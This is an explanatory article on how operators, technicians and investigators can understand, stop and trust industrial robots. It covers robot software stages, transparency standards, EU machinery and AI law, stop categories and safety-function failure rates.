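# Making robots controllable, reliable and understandable to the people who operate and repair them

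## What it takes to understand what a robot did

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do next and moves itself or the things around it. While it works as expected, few people need to know how it computes each movement. When it does something unexpected, somebody has to work out what it did, why, and whether it is safe to start again. In a factory or warehouse, this job mostly falls to the operator, who starts, supervises and stops the robot in daily use, and the technician, who maintains it, finds faults and repairs it. The engineers who wrote its software may work for another company in another country, and they depend on whatever the robot recorded.

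A wheeled robot with one arm carries small parts from a store to an assembly bench. (The robot is fictional and its figures are illustrative.) Its action sequence, the ordered steps by which it completes the task, is to drive to the store, locate the part, grasp it, drive to the bench and place it. One afternoon it arrives at the bench, lowers its arm over the tray and opens its gripper, which holds no part.

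The person at the bench sees an empty tray, which is the symptom. The failure is that the robot did not deliver the part. The fault is the defect that caused the failure, and nobody at the bench can see what it is. The gripper may never have closed on the part, or the part may have fallen out of it in the aisle.

### From sensors to motors

Robots like this one work in a cycle that starts with sensors. Encoders count wheel turns, a laser scanner measures the distance to walls and shelves, a camera on the arm takes pictures of the bin, and a sensor in the gripper measures the gap between the fingers. None of them directly measures whether the gripper is holding a part, so software has to infer it, for example from a gap of 12 mm when the part is 12 mm wide.

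The robot's software makes that inference in its state estimate, which is its running best guess about where the robot is and what is around it. For a mobile robot's position, *Navigation Concepts*, the manual of the open-source navigation package Nav2, names odometry (adding up the robot's own movement, usually from wheel turns), localisation (finding the robot on a map) and sensor fusion (combining several sensors' readings into one estimate). The result is still a guess, because wheels slip and shelves get moved.

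The task layer is the software that chooses the robot's next action, such as grasping or driving. Nav2 does this with behaviour trees, which are trees of conditions and actions that the software checks repeatedly. When the robot needs to drive, a planner also works out a route.

The motion controller then makes the wheels and joints follow. ros2_control's *Getting Started* describes a common framework in which each pass of the loop reads the hardware, updates every active controller and writes the results back. A controller compares a reference value *r* with the measured value *y* and computes its command *u* from the difference. The simplest rule is *u* = *K*(*r* − *y*), where *K* sets how hard the motor pushes for a given error. If the elbow should be at 40 degrees and its encoder reads 38, the motor pushes in proportion to the 2-degree error. The arm moves, the sensors take new readings,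 and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times a second for the motion controller and ten times a second for the task layer.

A wrong action can start at any of these stages, and the stages after it will usually carry it out with no sign of trouble. If the position estimate is 3 cm off, the controller moves the gripper, very precisely, to a spot 3 cm from the part. Every fault in this table can end with an empty gripper at the bench:

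| Where the fault lies | What happens | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dust on the lens hides the part's edge and the gripper closes beside it | Clean the lens |
| State estimate | The estimated position is 3 cm off and the gripper closes on air | Correct the map or the localisation |
| Task layer | A rule treats "gripper closed" as "part held", so the robot leaves with nothing | Change the rule |
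| Motion controller | The arm swings too sharply and the part slips out | Retune the controller |
| Motor or gripper | Worn finger pads lose their grip during the drive | Replace the pads |
| Outside the robot | The bin is empty, or a passer-by takes the part | Refill the bin, or talk to people |

Most of these also require a second fault. For example, a robot that drops a part in the aisle should stop there. It reaches the bench only if nothing checks the gripper during the drive, so the technician may have to fix both the cause of the drop and the missing check.

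In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) studied a similar problem with a simulated robot that moves objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They split the job into seven actions and sorted the failures into three types (navigation, object detection and arm motion planning) with six causes, each with its own remedy. An object hidden behind another and an object that is missing both produce the same failed detection. Some causes are visible in the scene, but others are internal to the hardware or software, so an onlooker has little evidence of them. Failures are easier to detect in the simulation than with the parts robot, because the researchers define a failure as an action that reports an error and halts the task. The parts robot may report all five steps complete and still have no part.

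### ROS

Many robots run these stages as separate programs on top of ROS, the Robot Operating System, which is closer to a toolkit than to an operating system like Windows. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes the current generation, ROS 2, as free software that supplies communication between programs, many standard algorithms, and tools for debugging, simulation and logging. Its twelfth release came out in May 2026 and will be supported until May 2031 (ROS 2 Release Team, *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*), but a factory robot can easily stay in use longer than that.

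The basic unit in ROS is the node, typically a program or part of one with a single job. Nodes publish messages on named channels called topics. The parts robot's camera node, for instance, publishes images on a topic, and the nodes that need them subscribe to it. When a node needs a reply, it uses a service, which pairs a request with a response. Long jobs such as "drive to the bench" use an action, which has a goal, regular progress reports and a way to cancel.

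Macenski and colleagues point out that a developer can subscribe to any topic and watch its messages without changing anything else, which is useful for finding out what a robot did. So a technician with a laptop and the right access permissions could watch the gap between the fingers of the parts robot throughout a drive.

The technician sees only what the nodes publish, though. If the grasping node computes "part held" internally and never publishes it, there is no message to read. Nodes also run at their own rates and exchange messages asynchronously, which Macenski and colleagues concede can make deterministic execution harder to achieve. Events in two runs from the same starting point may therefore occur in a different order, which makes it harder for a technician to reproduce a failure.

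### Learned policies and VLAs

People wrote the rules for every stage of the robot described so far. A learned policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into robot actions, and it learns its behaviour through training, often on recordings of a person steering the arm. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) arranges robot control methods on five levels. The first is fixed trajectories, the second is routines that adjust to sensor readings, and the third is solutions for one problem on one machine. The fourth is foundation models, which developers train broadly and then adapt to a task with little extra work. The fifth is generalist systems that take on a new task from an instruction or a demonstration alone, a level that Kube and colleagues think robotics has not yet reached.

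A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the steel bracket", and outputs robot actions. Many VLAs output these actions in short batches called action chunks. A chunk might hold 50 arm positions covering the next second. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk while the network computes the next one from newer images. Chunks give a large, slow network time to compute and tend to make the movement smoother, but the arm can briefly follow motions based on an old image. If the bracket rolls 2 cm just after a chunk begins, the gripper may close where the bracket used to be.

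The larger change for the technician is that the stages merge. Hand-written software stores the part's position as a number, which the technician can check with a ruler. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that goes straight from images to motions doesn't have to output that number, even if it represents the position internally.

It is hard to say how soon this will matter on factory floors. Kube and colleagues scored 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of them. A language model assisted with the scoring, and expert judgements served as a check. For now, a parts robot is more likely to use a hand-written task layer, perhaps with a learned policy for the grasp.

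### Five properties that come apart

People often say they want a robot they can "understand" or "trust", and this runs together several things that call for different engineering.

Controllability is the degree to which people can limit, stop, correct and restart the robot whenever they need to. Reliability is the probability that the robot completes its task without failure under stated conditions, and it lets a production planner count on the delivery. Predictability is how well a person who knows the robot's goal can foresee its next action, which lets the person at the bench keep a hand out of the way. Inspectability is how much of the robot's internal readings, estimates and choices a technician can see, live or afterwards, in order to trace a failure to a fault. Explainability is how well the robot or its tools can explain why it did something in terms the person asking can use, so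 that an operator can decide what to do next without reading logs.

If the parts robot completes 995 of 1,000 deliveries but keeps no records, it is reliable, but its five failures will probably never be explained. If it always reaches for the same spot in the bin, everybody can predict the reach after a week, including the miss that follows when somebody has nudged the bin. A stop button that works every time makes the robot controllable, but the operator who presses it learns nothing about the missing part. A robot can also be understandable but hard to control. A technician might watch on a screen as the part slips from the fingers, while the robot keeps driving because its software handles a stop request only at the end of a step.

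Inspectability and explainability are easy to confuse. A robot that records every message may give the technician all the evidence there is but give the operator nothing usable. It is worse when a robot gives explanations that nobody can check. For example, a screen might show "Part not in store" whenever the robot reaches the bench without a part, because a programmer once thought that was the most common reason. The operator gets a quick and plausible answer, but if the part fell out in the aisle, the technician will go to the wrong end of the building. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually determined the robot's action, and nobody can check that without some inspectability.

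### Injuries and deaths at work

An empty tray delays work by a few minutes, but in safety-critical work a wrong movement can injure someone. The person looking for the fault is often the one within reach, because they walk up to the robot, lean over the gripper and wipe the camera to see why it has stopped. Regardless of any legal duty on the employer, that person needs to know whether the robot has lost power or is only waiting for a signal and could move again.

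Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths involving robots by searching the written descriptions in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a federal record of deaths at work. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the worker. The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 deaths. Seventeen of those 24 descriptions specify the kind of maintenance, and 12 of them describe unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These shares are lower bounds, since some descriptions lack detail. The total is probably also low, because the census had no separate code for robots and Layne had to rely on keywords. Only seven of the deaths involved mobile robots.

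Some of the cases that Layne summarises from official investigations closely resemble that of the parts robot. In one, a worker was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed the worker. In Layne's account, the robot in each of these cases still had power because nobody had properly shut it down or locked it out (isolated it so that it could not restart).

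South Korean injury records show a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 robot accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, drawn from labour ministry statistics and national safety agency reports. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened during operation, but in abnormal jobs such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot, so some clearing work is counted as operation rather than maintenance.

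Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims in the state's insurance database. Most were minor, with 917 involving only medical care or at most a week off work. Six workers had permanent total disabilities, and one claim was for a death. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period, but the researchers didn't have the employee numbers needed to calculate rates. They give no figure for claims involving maintenance. In one case, an employee working on an automated guided vehicle reached underneath for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over the employee's hand. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, counted 77 robot accidents in the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's severe injury reports for 2015–2022, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones.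 They asked for more detailed narratives in those reports.

The American deaths and the Korean injuries both suggest that maintaining, clearing and troubleshooting robots is dangerous, but they do not show that people got hurt because they could not tell what the robot was doing. Lee and colleagues trace the accidents to causes such as haste, fatigue, stress and poor work organisation, and do not report difficulty understanding the robot as a cause. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI hazards at work, does list unpredictable interaction with workers as a way AI-controlled machines may cause injury, but it gives no count of such injuries.

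## Deciding who must be able to understand what

When the parts robot arrives at the bench with an empty gripper, the operator needs to know whether to send it back to the store or call for help. The technician needs to know which component to look at first. If the arm had hit somebody on the way, an accident investigator, perhaps months later, would want a record of the minutes before the impact. A single screen or log is unlikely to serve all of them. If a purchaser writes only "the robot must be transparent" into a contract, the requirement doesn't specify who must be able to understand what, so nobody can tell at delivery whether the supplier has met it.

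A testable requirement names a person, a question that person must be able to answer, and a test the robot can fail. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, helps with the first two.

### The levels of IEEE 7001

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard and the reasoning behind it. In the draft, transparency means that a system or its designers give information to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

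The draft sets a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five stakeholder groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, incident and accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each defined level above 0 describes a property that an assessor can find present or absent. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time would already have or could easily add. Some higher levels needed techniques that were still being researched.

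For robots, the scales for users and accident investigators run roughly as follows:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | An interactive simulation or visualisation in place of a plain manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor commands |
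| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action on request | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools from the designers for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also has everything from levels 1 to 3. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer the simulation instead of the manual, and a purchaser who wants both has to ask for them.

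For the parts robot, the difference between level 3 and level 4 matters a good deal to investigators. Suppose the fault lies in the rule that treats "gripper closed" as "part held". A level 3 log records that the robot decided to leave the store, while a level 4 log also records that it did so because the gripper had closed, so investigators can identify the faulty rule. Winfield and colleagues warn that level 4 requires access to processes inside the control system that a robot's programming interface would not normally expose.

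The scale for bystanders starts with the robot identifying itself as a machine, then adds warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers get evidence of how the maker checked the system. At higher levels, they may also need the source code, the materials to repeat the checks and, if the system learns, details of its training data. The scale for lawyers concerns the company more than the robot, and covers matters such as quality management and ethical risk assessment.

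A robot only has to reach level 1 for a single group to comply, so a manual alone would be enough. Winfield and colleagues themselves say it is misleading to state only that a robot complies, and they want the result for each group reported instead.

A bigger problem for a factory is that the five groups do not include the technicians who repair robots, although the paper observes that a repair engineer needs to understand a robot better than a naive user does. The paper mentions maintainers only among the people who are supposed to apply the standard. A technician can use the users' manual and the investigators' log, but may have to read the log quickly because a production line is waiting, whereas an investigator may have weeks to study it.

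### Assessing a toy bear and specifying a vacuum cleaner

An assessor can use the scales to rate an existing system. The draft calls this a System Transparency Assessment. Winfield and colleagues demonstrate it with RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear with Wi-Fi, a chatbot, cameras for eyes and motorised limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found hazards such as overheating batteries and a child or parent trusting the bear too much. It had also found that the bear kept no event log, which would make an accident almost impossible to investigate. For the transparency assessment, Winfield and colleagues assume that the maker has since added a recorder.

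The assessor then looks for evidence group by group. Parents get a manual that explains the risks, and both parents and children get an interactive online guide, so the bear has levels 1 and 2 for users. It announces that it is a robot whenever it powers up or wakes, which gives it level 1 for the public. It has level 2 for certifiers because it is certified under a toy safety standard and descriptions of the system and its validation are available. Its data log gives it level 2 for investigators, and lawyers can obtain its ethical risk assessment, which gives it level 2 for lawyers. The assessor does not combine these levels into a total.

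The investigators' rating depends on the assumed recorder, and without it the bear would probably get 0. Because that scale is cumulative, level 2 also means that somebody can play back the scene around the bear, which is awkward for a toy in a child's bedroom. The outline's only evidence is the logging system. A real assessor should at least stage an accident and try to retrieve the record. None of the ratings shows whether a parent who read the manual understood it.

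A System Transparency Specification applies the same scales to a product that does not exist yet. In the example, nextVac, a fictional maker of domestic robot vacuum cleaners, wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. It asks for levels 1 and 2 for users and for the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. The certifiers' evidence includes certification against standards such as ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots.

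nextVac also writes down why it leaves levels out. It wants no "why did you do that?" function, because the cleaner has few behaviours and will signal them with lights and sounds. It does not log the reasons for decisions, because the behaviours are few and the robot does not learn. Recording such refusals is a good habit, since it gives a later reader something to challenge. In this case the reason would not carry over to the parts robot, which also has few behaviours but many possible causes for an empty gripper.

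### Requirements for the parts robot

Suppose the purchaser first writes, "The robot shall explain its failures." To make this testable, the purchaser has to decide who needs the explanation and what for. The operator, for example, has to choose between sending the robot back to the store and searching the aisle, and so needs to know where the robot lost the part. The requirement becomes: "Within 10 seconds of the robot arriving without a part, the screen shall show whether the robot lost the part before or after leaving the store."

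The tester then needs to know the right answer in advance. For example, the tester can take the part out of the gripper in the aisle and see what the screen shows. If the tester only checked that an explanation appeared, the screen that always shows "Part not in store" would pass, even though the draft requires honest information.

Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. Some of the tests should therefore score what a person concludes or does, rather than what the robot displays.

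A short set of requirements for the parts robot might look like this (all figures are illustrative):

| Who | What they must be able to find out | Test | Nearest level in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the bench | Whether a motionless arm may move again | Ten newcomers each watch 20 pauses from a safe distance and judge at least 19 correctly | Public, 1 |
| Operator | Whether the robot lost the part before or after leaving the store | A tester removes the part in the store 10 times and in the aisle 10 times, and the screen is right within 10 seconds every time | Users, 3 |
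| Technician | Which readings and which rule led to each step | An engineer plants six different faults, one at a time, and a technician who has not seen them finds at least five within 30 minutes each | Investigators, 4 and 5 |
| Accident investigator | What the robot sensed, decided and did in the last 10 minutes | A tester cuts the power during a drive, and an outside engineer recovers the full log without the supplier's help | Investigators, 3 |
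| Safety certifier | How the supplier checked the safety software | An assessor picks one of the supplier's tests at random and repeats it from the documents | Certifiers, upper levels |

The technician's test takes the most work to prepare, because somebody has to create six realistic faults and keep them secret, but it is also the closest to the real job. A supplier who objects to the 30-minute limit can propose another, so that any disagreement is about a specific number.

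Transparency can conflict with privacy and security. The investigator's log may contain pictures of everybody who walked through the aisle, and a detailed view of the software may help an attacker. Winfield and colleagues recognise both conflicts and recommend using an ethical risk assessment to choose the levels. For the parts robot, that might mean deleting camera images after a few days unless there has been an accident.

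### What EU machinery law requires

A purchaser can negotiate everything in that table, but the law sets a minimum. In the EU, that minimum will come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Its Annex III contains the health and safety requirements that manufacturers must meet. The Annex uses "operator" for anyone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, so the word covers both the parts robot's operator and its technician.

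These are the duties that bear most directly on understanding a robot:

| Place in Annex III | What the manufacturer must provide | Which machines | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.6(g) | Communication of planned actions, such as what the machine will do and why | Where relevant, those with self-evolving behaviour that can work at varying levels of autonomy | Operators, including technicians |
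| 1.1.9 | Identification of the installed software that safe operation depends on | All | Not specified, but it must be easily accessible at all times |
| 1.2.1, second paragraph, (f) | A log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale or first use, available for five years after the upload | All | A national authority that makes a reasoned request |
| 1.2.1, third paragraph, (b) | Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, kept for one year after collection | Those with self-evolving behaviour that can work at varying levels of autonomy | A national authority that makes a reasoned request |
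| 1.6.1 | A connection for diagnostic fault-finding equipment | Automated machinery, and others where necessary | Whoever is looking for the fault |
| 3.2.4 | Remote information and alerts about the machine's operation | Autonomous mobile machinery, where relevant | The person supervising it |

Section 1.1.6(g) comes closest to a legal duty to explain, but it is only one of the ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account when reducing the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, and it covers only planned actions. The parts robot could clearly state what it is going to do and why by announcing that it is driving to the bench to deliver a part, even though its gripper is empty. The provision does not require it to explain afterwards where the part went.

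The two retained records will not settle that either. Under section 1.2.1, both exist "exclusively" to show a competent national authority, after its reasoned request, that the machine conforms to Annex III. The duty to keep them therefore does not by itself give a technician access. The one-year record also covers only safety decisions, such as whether to stop for a person in the aisle, so it would normally not include a wrong conclusion that the gripper holds a part.

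Manufacturers can keep a separate, fuller maintenance log, and purchasers can demand one in the contract. The word "exclusively" makes it less clear whether manufacturers could also open the legally required records to technicians.

The diagnostic connection in section 1.6.1 is meant for fault-finding, but the text does not list the data it must provide. Two suppliers might both fit the connector, yet one could offer every sensor reading and the other only a few error codes. The software identification in section 1.1.9 may also help technicians find faults. If deliveries started to fail on a Tuesday and somebody had changed the safety software on Monday evening, the technician could start by checking that change. The same section requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, but it does not give technicians access to that evidence.

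Section 3.2.4 may matter more to the operator than the duty to communicate plans, because it does not depend on self-evolving behaviour. Where it applies, the supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and must be alerted when an unforeseen or dangerous situation requires intervention. The machine must not be able to operate while this supervisory function is inactive. An empty gripper might count as an unforeseen situation, but the section is mainly about safety, and a manufacturer could reasonably argue that a missing part endangers nobody.

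The instructions for use must include the diagrams and explanations needed for maintenance and repair, and the procedure to follow after a breakdown. If the machine is likely to jam, the instructions must also explain how to clear it safely. These requirements roughly match level 1 for users in the IEEE draft, with more attention to when people reach into a machine.

### The dispute over "self-evolving"

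The duty to communicate plans and the one-year record both depend on whether a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The Machinery Regulation does not define the phrase. It covers a robot that keeps learning at work and almost certainly excludes a parts robot with entirely hand-written rules. A robot whose neural network learned to grasp parts before delivery and has not changed since is harder to classify.

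Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that such a frozen network counts because the risk comes from behaviour that emerged during training, rather than from written rules, and remains after training stops. It also says that most machine-learning systems in use are frozen. The argument makes sense as safety policy, but the company cites expert interpretations without naming them, and it sells AI assurance services, for which a broad reading would create demand.

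The wording gives some support to a narrower reading. The general principles of Annex III require manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise over the machine's lifecycle from an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, and a frozen network will not evolve. Annex I, which lists the products that need special assessment, refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". If every trained network were self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would add very little.

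The narrow reading also has a problem. Section 1.2.1 prohibits changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes that the machine generates itself while learning. A safety function that kept learning in a factory would therefore be hard to make compliant. If only such functions counted as self-evolving, the special categories in Annex I would be nearly empty, and it would be hard to explain why they were created. Although the narrow reading fits the wording somewhat better, a manufacturer with a frozen network would be wise to prepare for the broad one, which fits the apparent purpose.

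If the network ensures a safety function, such as detecting people in the robot's path, and counts as self-evolving, it belongs in Part A of Annex I. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, must then be involved. For a network built into a machine, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) limit this assessment to the embedded system, so the body would examine the parts robot's person detector but not its arm.

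A network that only chooses how to grasp a bracket has no safety function and would not trigger that assessment. But section 1.1.6(g) is not limited to safety functions, so under the broad reading, a frozen grasping network alone could oblige the manufacturer to make the robot communicate its plans.

Official guidance may narrow the dispute. According to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by the compliance software company IBF Solutions last updated on 11 November 2026, the European Commission's expert group had endorsed a chapter covering software protection and the five-year log, but the drafting group had not fully agreed its text on AI safety functions. The Commission has confirmed that the official guidance will not be binding, so a court could still read the phrase differently.

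### Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct rules

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has its own requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI safety components of products that need third-party assessment. A learned person detector on the parts robot could therefore have come under both the AI Act and the machinery rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026 by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, including the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so the detailed requirements have to come from the law covering that type of product.

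The Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The new requirements must reflect those in the AI Act on matters such as risk management, logging, information for the organisations that use a system, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply to the products still in Section A.

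These additions might eventually give users of a robot better information than the present Annex III does, but only about its high-risk AI systems, which in machinery are mostly safety components. Regulation 2026/1744 also revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component, and under its recitals, a system that serves only automation or performance does not perform a safety function. The additions would probably not cover a grasping network unless its failure could endanger somebody.

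Industry argues for the change on the grounds that a manufacturer should not have to prove the safety of the same component twice. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Under the new arrangement, its manufacturer should in principle no longer need both a conformity assessment under the AI Act and another for the complete machine. The recitals of Regulation 2026/1744 also describe a heavier compliance burden than expected, partly because the supporting standards were late.

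The duplication was probably smaller than this suggests. According to the same recitals, the AI Act already allowed companies to build its checks into their existing risk and quality management. Before the change, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery had advised that a machinery body could check a system against the AI Act's requirements without becoming a full notified body under that Act. Manufacturers would still have had to follow two sets of legal requirements, but they might have needed only one assessor.

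Trade unions can reasonably object that workers are giving up rules whose text is known for rules the Commission has not yet written. EUROGIP describes the change as reorganising duties rather than removing them, but it also thinks the effect will depend on what the Commission's delegated acts contain.

A more specific objection is that people who work beside the parts robot could lose the right to be told about its learned person detector, unless other employment or safety law gives them that right. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. The delegated acts do not have to reflect that article, and the Machinery Regulation deals mainly with how manufacturers design and sell machines.

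EUROGIP said on 6 August 2026 that the delegated act was still to come. Until machinery standards cover high-risk AI, a manufacturer can follow the standards for the AI Act, and authorities will then presume that the system meets the corresponding requirements of Annex III. If the Commission takes until its deadline, Annex III will apply for about 18 months without the additional AI requirements. Moving machinery to Section B did not cause that gap, because the same Regulation also postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in other products to August 2028.

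## Limiting and stopping the robot, and measuring its reliability

An operator can stop the parts robot without knowing why its arm is moving, because the robot has a safety controller. This is separate, certified hardware and software that enforces limits and stops the robot regardless of the task layer's commands. For example, if the arm is limited to 0.5 m/s near the bench and goes faster, the safety controller stops it, whether the cause is a typing error in a hand-written rule or a neural network that nobody can interpret. (This figure and the others for the parts robot are illustrative.)

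According to the *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer of robot arms, the controller in its arms can limit each joint's position and speed, the force at the tool and the arm's momentum. It can also enforce up to eight virtual planes that mark out where the arm may go. Two independent channels monitor each other so that a single fault cannot disable a safety function.

The safety controller's inputs also have to be separate from the task layer. If the controller relied on the task layer to report whether anybody was near the arm, a mistake in the task layer would switch off the protection. Somebody could also weaken the protection by changing a limit. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, suggests quickly checking for such changes by comparing the checksum of the safety settings, a number computed from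 all of them, with the one from the last inspection.

A safety controller also has limited information. It measures things like speed, position and force, but not whether the gripper is holding a part, so it would let the robot run all day without delivering anything.

### What happens when the robot stops

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, so the arm can leave its programmed path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* points out. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the arm to rest in a controlled way and then lose power. In a category 2 stop, the motors bring the arm to rest and stay powered to hold it in position.

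In a category 0 stop, the arm could swing a few centimetres towards somebody's hand, and a gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop its part, so this category is less safe than it may sound. After a category 2 stop, the arm looks the same as one without power, but it may start again by itself. The requirements for the parts robot therefore included a test of whether newcomers can tell if a motionless arm may move again.

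The categories describe how a robot stops. Standards also distinguish stops by their purpose:

| Stop | What it is for | Usual category | Getting going again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | Ending work, for example at the end of a shift | Depends on the design | An ordinary start |
| Protective stop | Protecting a person whom a scanner or light curtain has detected | Often 2 | Automatic, or after a manual reset |
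| Emergency stop | Averting danger when somebody presses the red button | 0 or 1 | A manual reset, then a separate start |

An emergency stop overrides every other control, but its effect depends on the make of robot. ABB's manual for its IRB 2600 arm lists category 0 as the default and category 1 as the preferred setting, while Universal Robots uses category 1. A technician who works on both should check how each is set before starting work. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop, so that the emergency stop still works if the protective stop's circuit fails.

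People tend to use the emergency stop for every kind of stop because it is large, red and within reach. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, adds a safety function for the normal stop, partly to reduce this misuse, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A normal stop should itself be safe. For example, the robot should keep hold of its load.

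### Moving the arm by hand and restarting

The scanner is of little use when the technician has to move the arm to look for a fault, because it would stop the robot as soon as the technician came near. The robot therefore has different operating modes. In automatic mode, it runs its program behind whatever safeguards the risk assessment requires. In manual mode, it moves only while a trained person holds an enabling switch, usually on a handheld control unit called a teach pendant.

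The enabling switch has three positions, and the robot can move only while the person holds the switch in the middle one. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. OSHA gives 250 mm/s as the maximum speed in ordinary manual mode. At that speed, if a technician takes 0.7 seconds to react, the arm travels about 17 cm before it starts to stop, which is dangerous but may leave time to pull a hand away.

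Some robots also have a high-speed manual mode for checking a program at its real pace. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide from the German accident insurers, calls this mode T2 and requires an additional button press to select the high speed. The mode selector must also be lockable in each position, so that a technician who switches the robot to manual can take the key and prevent anyone else from switching it back to automatic.

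The 2025 edition also requires a "single point of control". While the technician is controlling the robot through the pendant, an engineer or scheduling program elsewhere cannot start a movement. This matters more for a mobile robot than for a fixed arm, because the software that sends it on deliveries often runs on another computer.

Restarting needs as much care as stopping. After an emergency stop on the ABB arm, someone has to reset the emergency stop button and then press a second button to switch the motors on, so that releasing the first button does not set the arm in motion. After a protective stop, OSHA allows the robot to resume automatically if the system can ensure that nobody is within the safeguarded space. A scanner that cannot detect a technician crouching behind the bench does not meet this condition, so the robot should wait for a manual reset from a place with a clear view.

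The task layer can also cause trouble if it continues with an old command after a restart. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study in which up to 96 two-armed robots learned tasks together, a remote computer worked out the robots' actions from their camera images. An action could therefore arrive after a robot's control program had crashed and restarted, and the arm would then have moved based on outdated images. The researchers labelled every action with the program run that had requested it, and the new run discarded actions requested by the previous one. The parts robot should likewise discard old commands after a restart and look again before it moves, since the technician may have taken the part out of the gripper.

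None of these stops replaces locking out the power during repairs, because anyone passing by can reset an emergency stop, and a category 2 stop leaves the motors powered. OSHA calls for controlling power and other hazardous energy during maintenance. If the technician has to work inside the safeguarded space with the power on, it calls for the robot to be in manual mode.

### How often a safety function may fail

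Safety functions can fail too. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades them by performance level, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect people, so a scanner that stops the robot for no reason does not count.

Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* gives the ranges from the standard's 2006 edition. The last column shows some levels that IBF Solutions reports from ISO 10218:2025:

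| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 hours | |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 hours | Usual level for very weak robots |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | About 333,000 hours | Emergency stop |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million hours | Protective stop, enabling switch, reduced speed |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million hours | |

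If the parts robot runs for 4,000 hours a year, a protective stop with the highest failure rate that level d allows would fail dangerously about once in 250 years. A company with 1,000 such robots should expect up to four of these failures a year. A failure injures someone only if a person needs the protective stop before anyone notices that it has failed.

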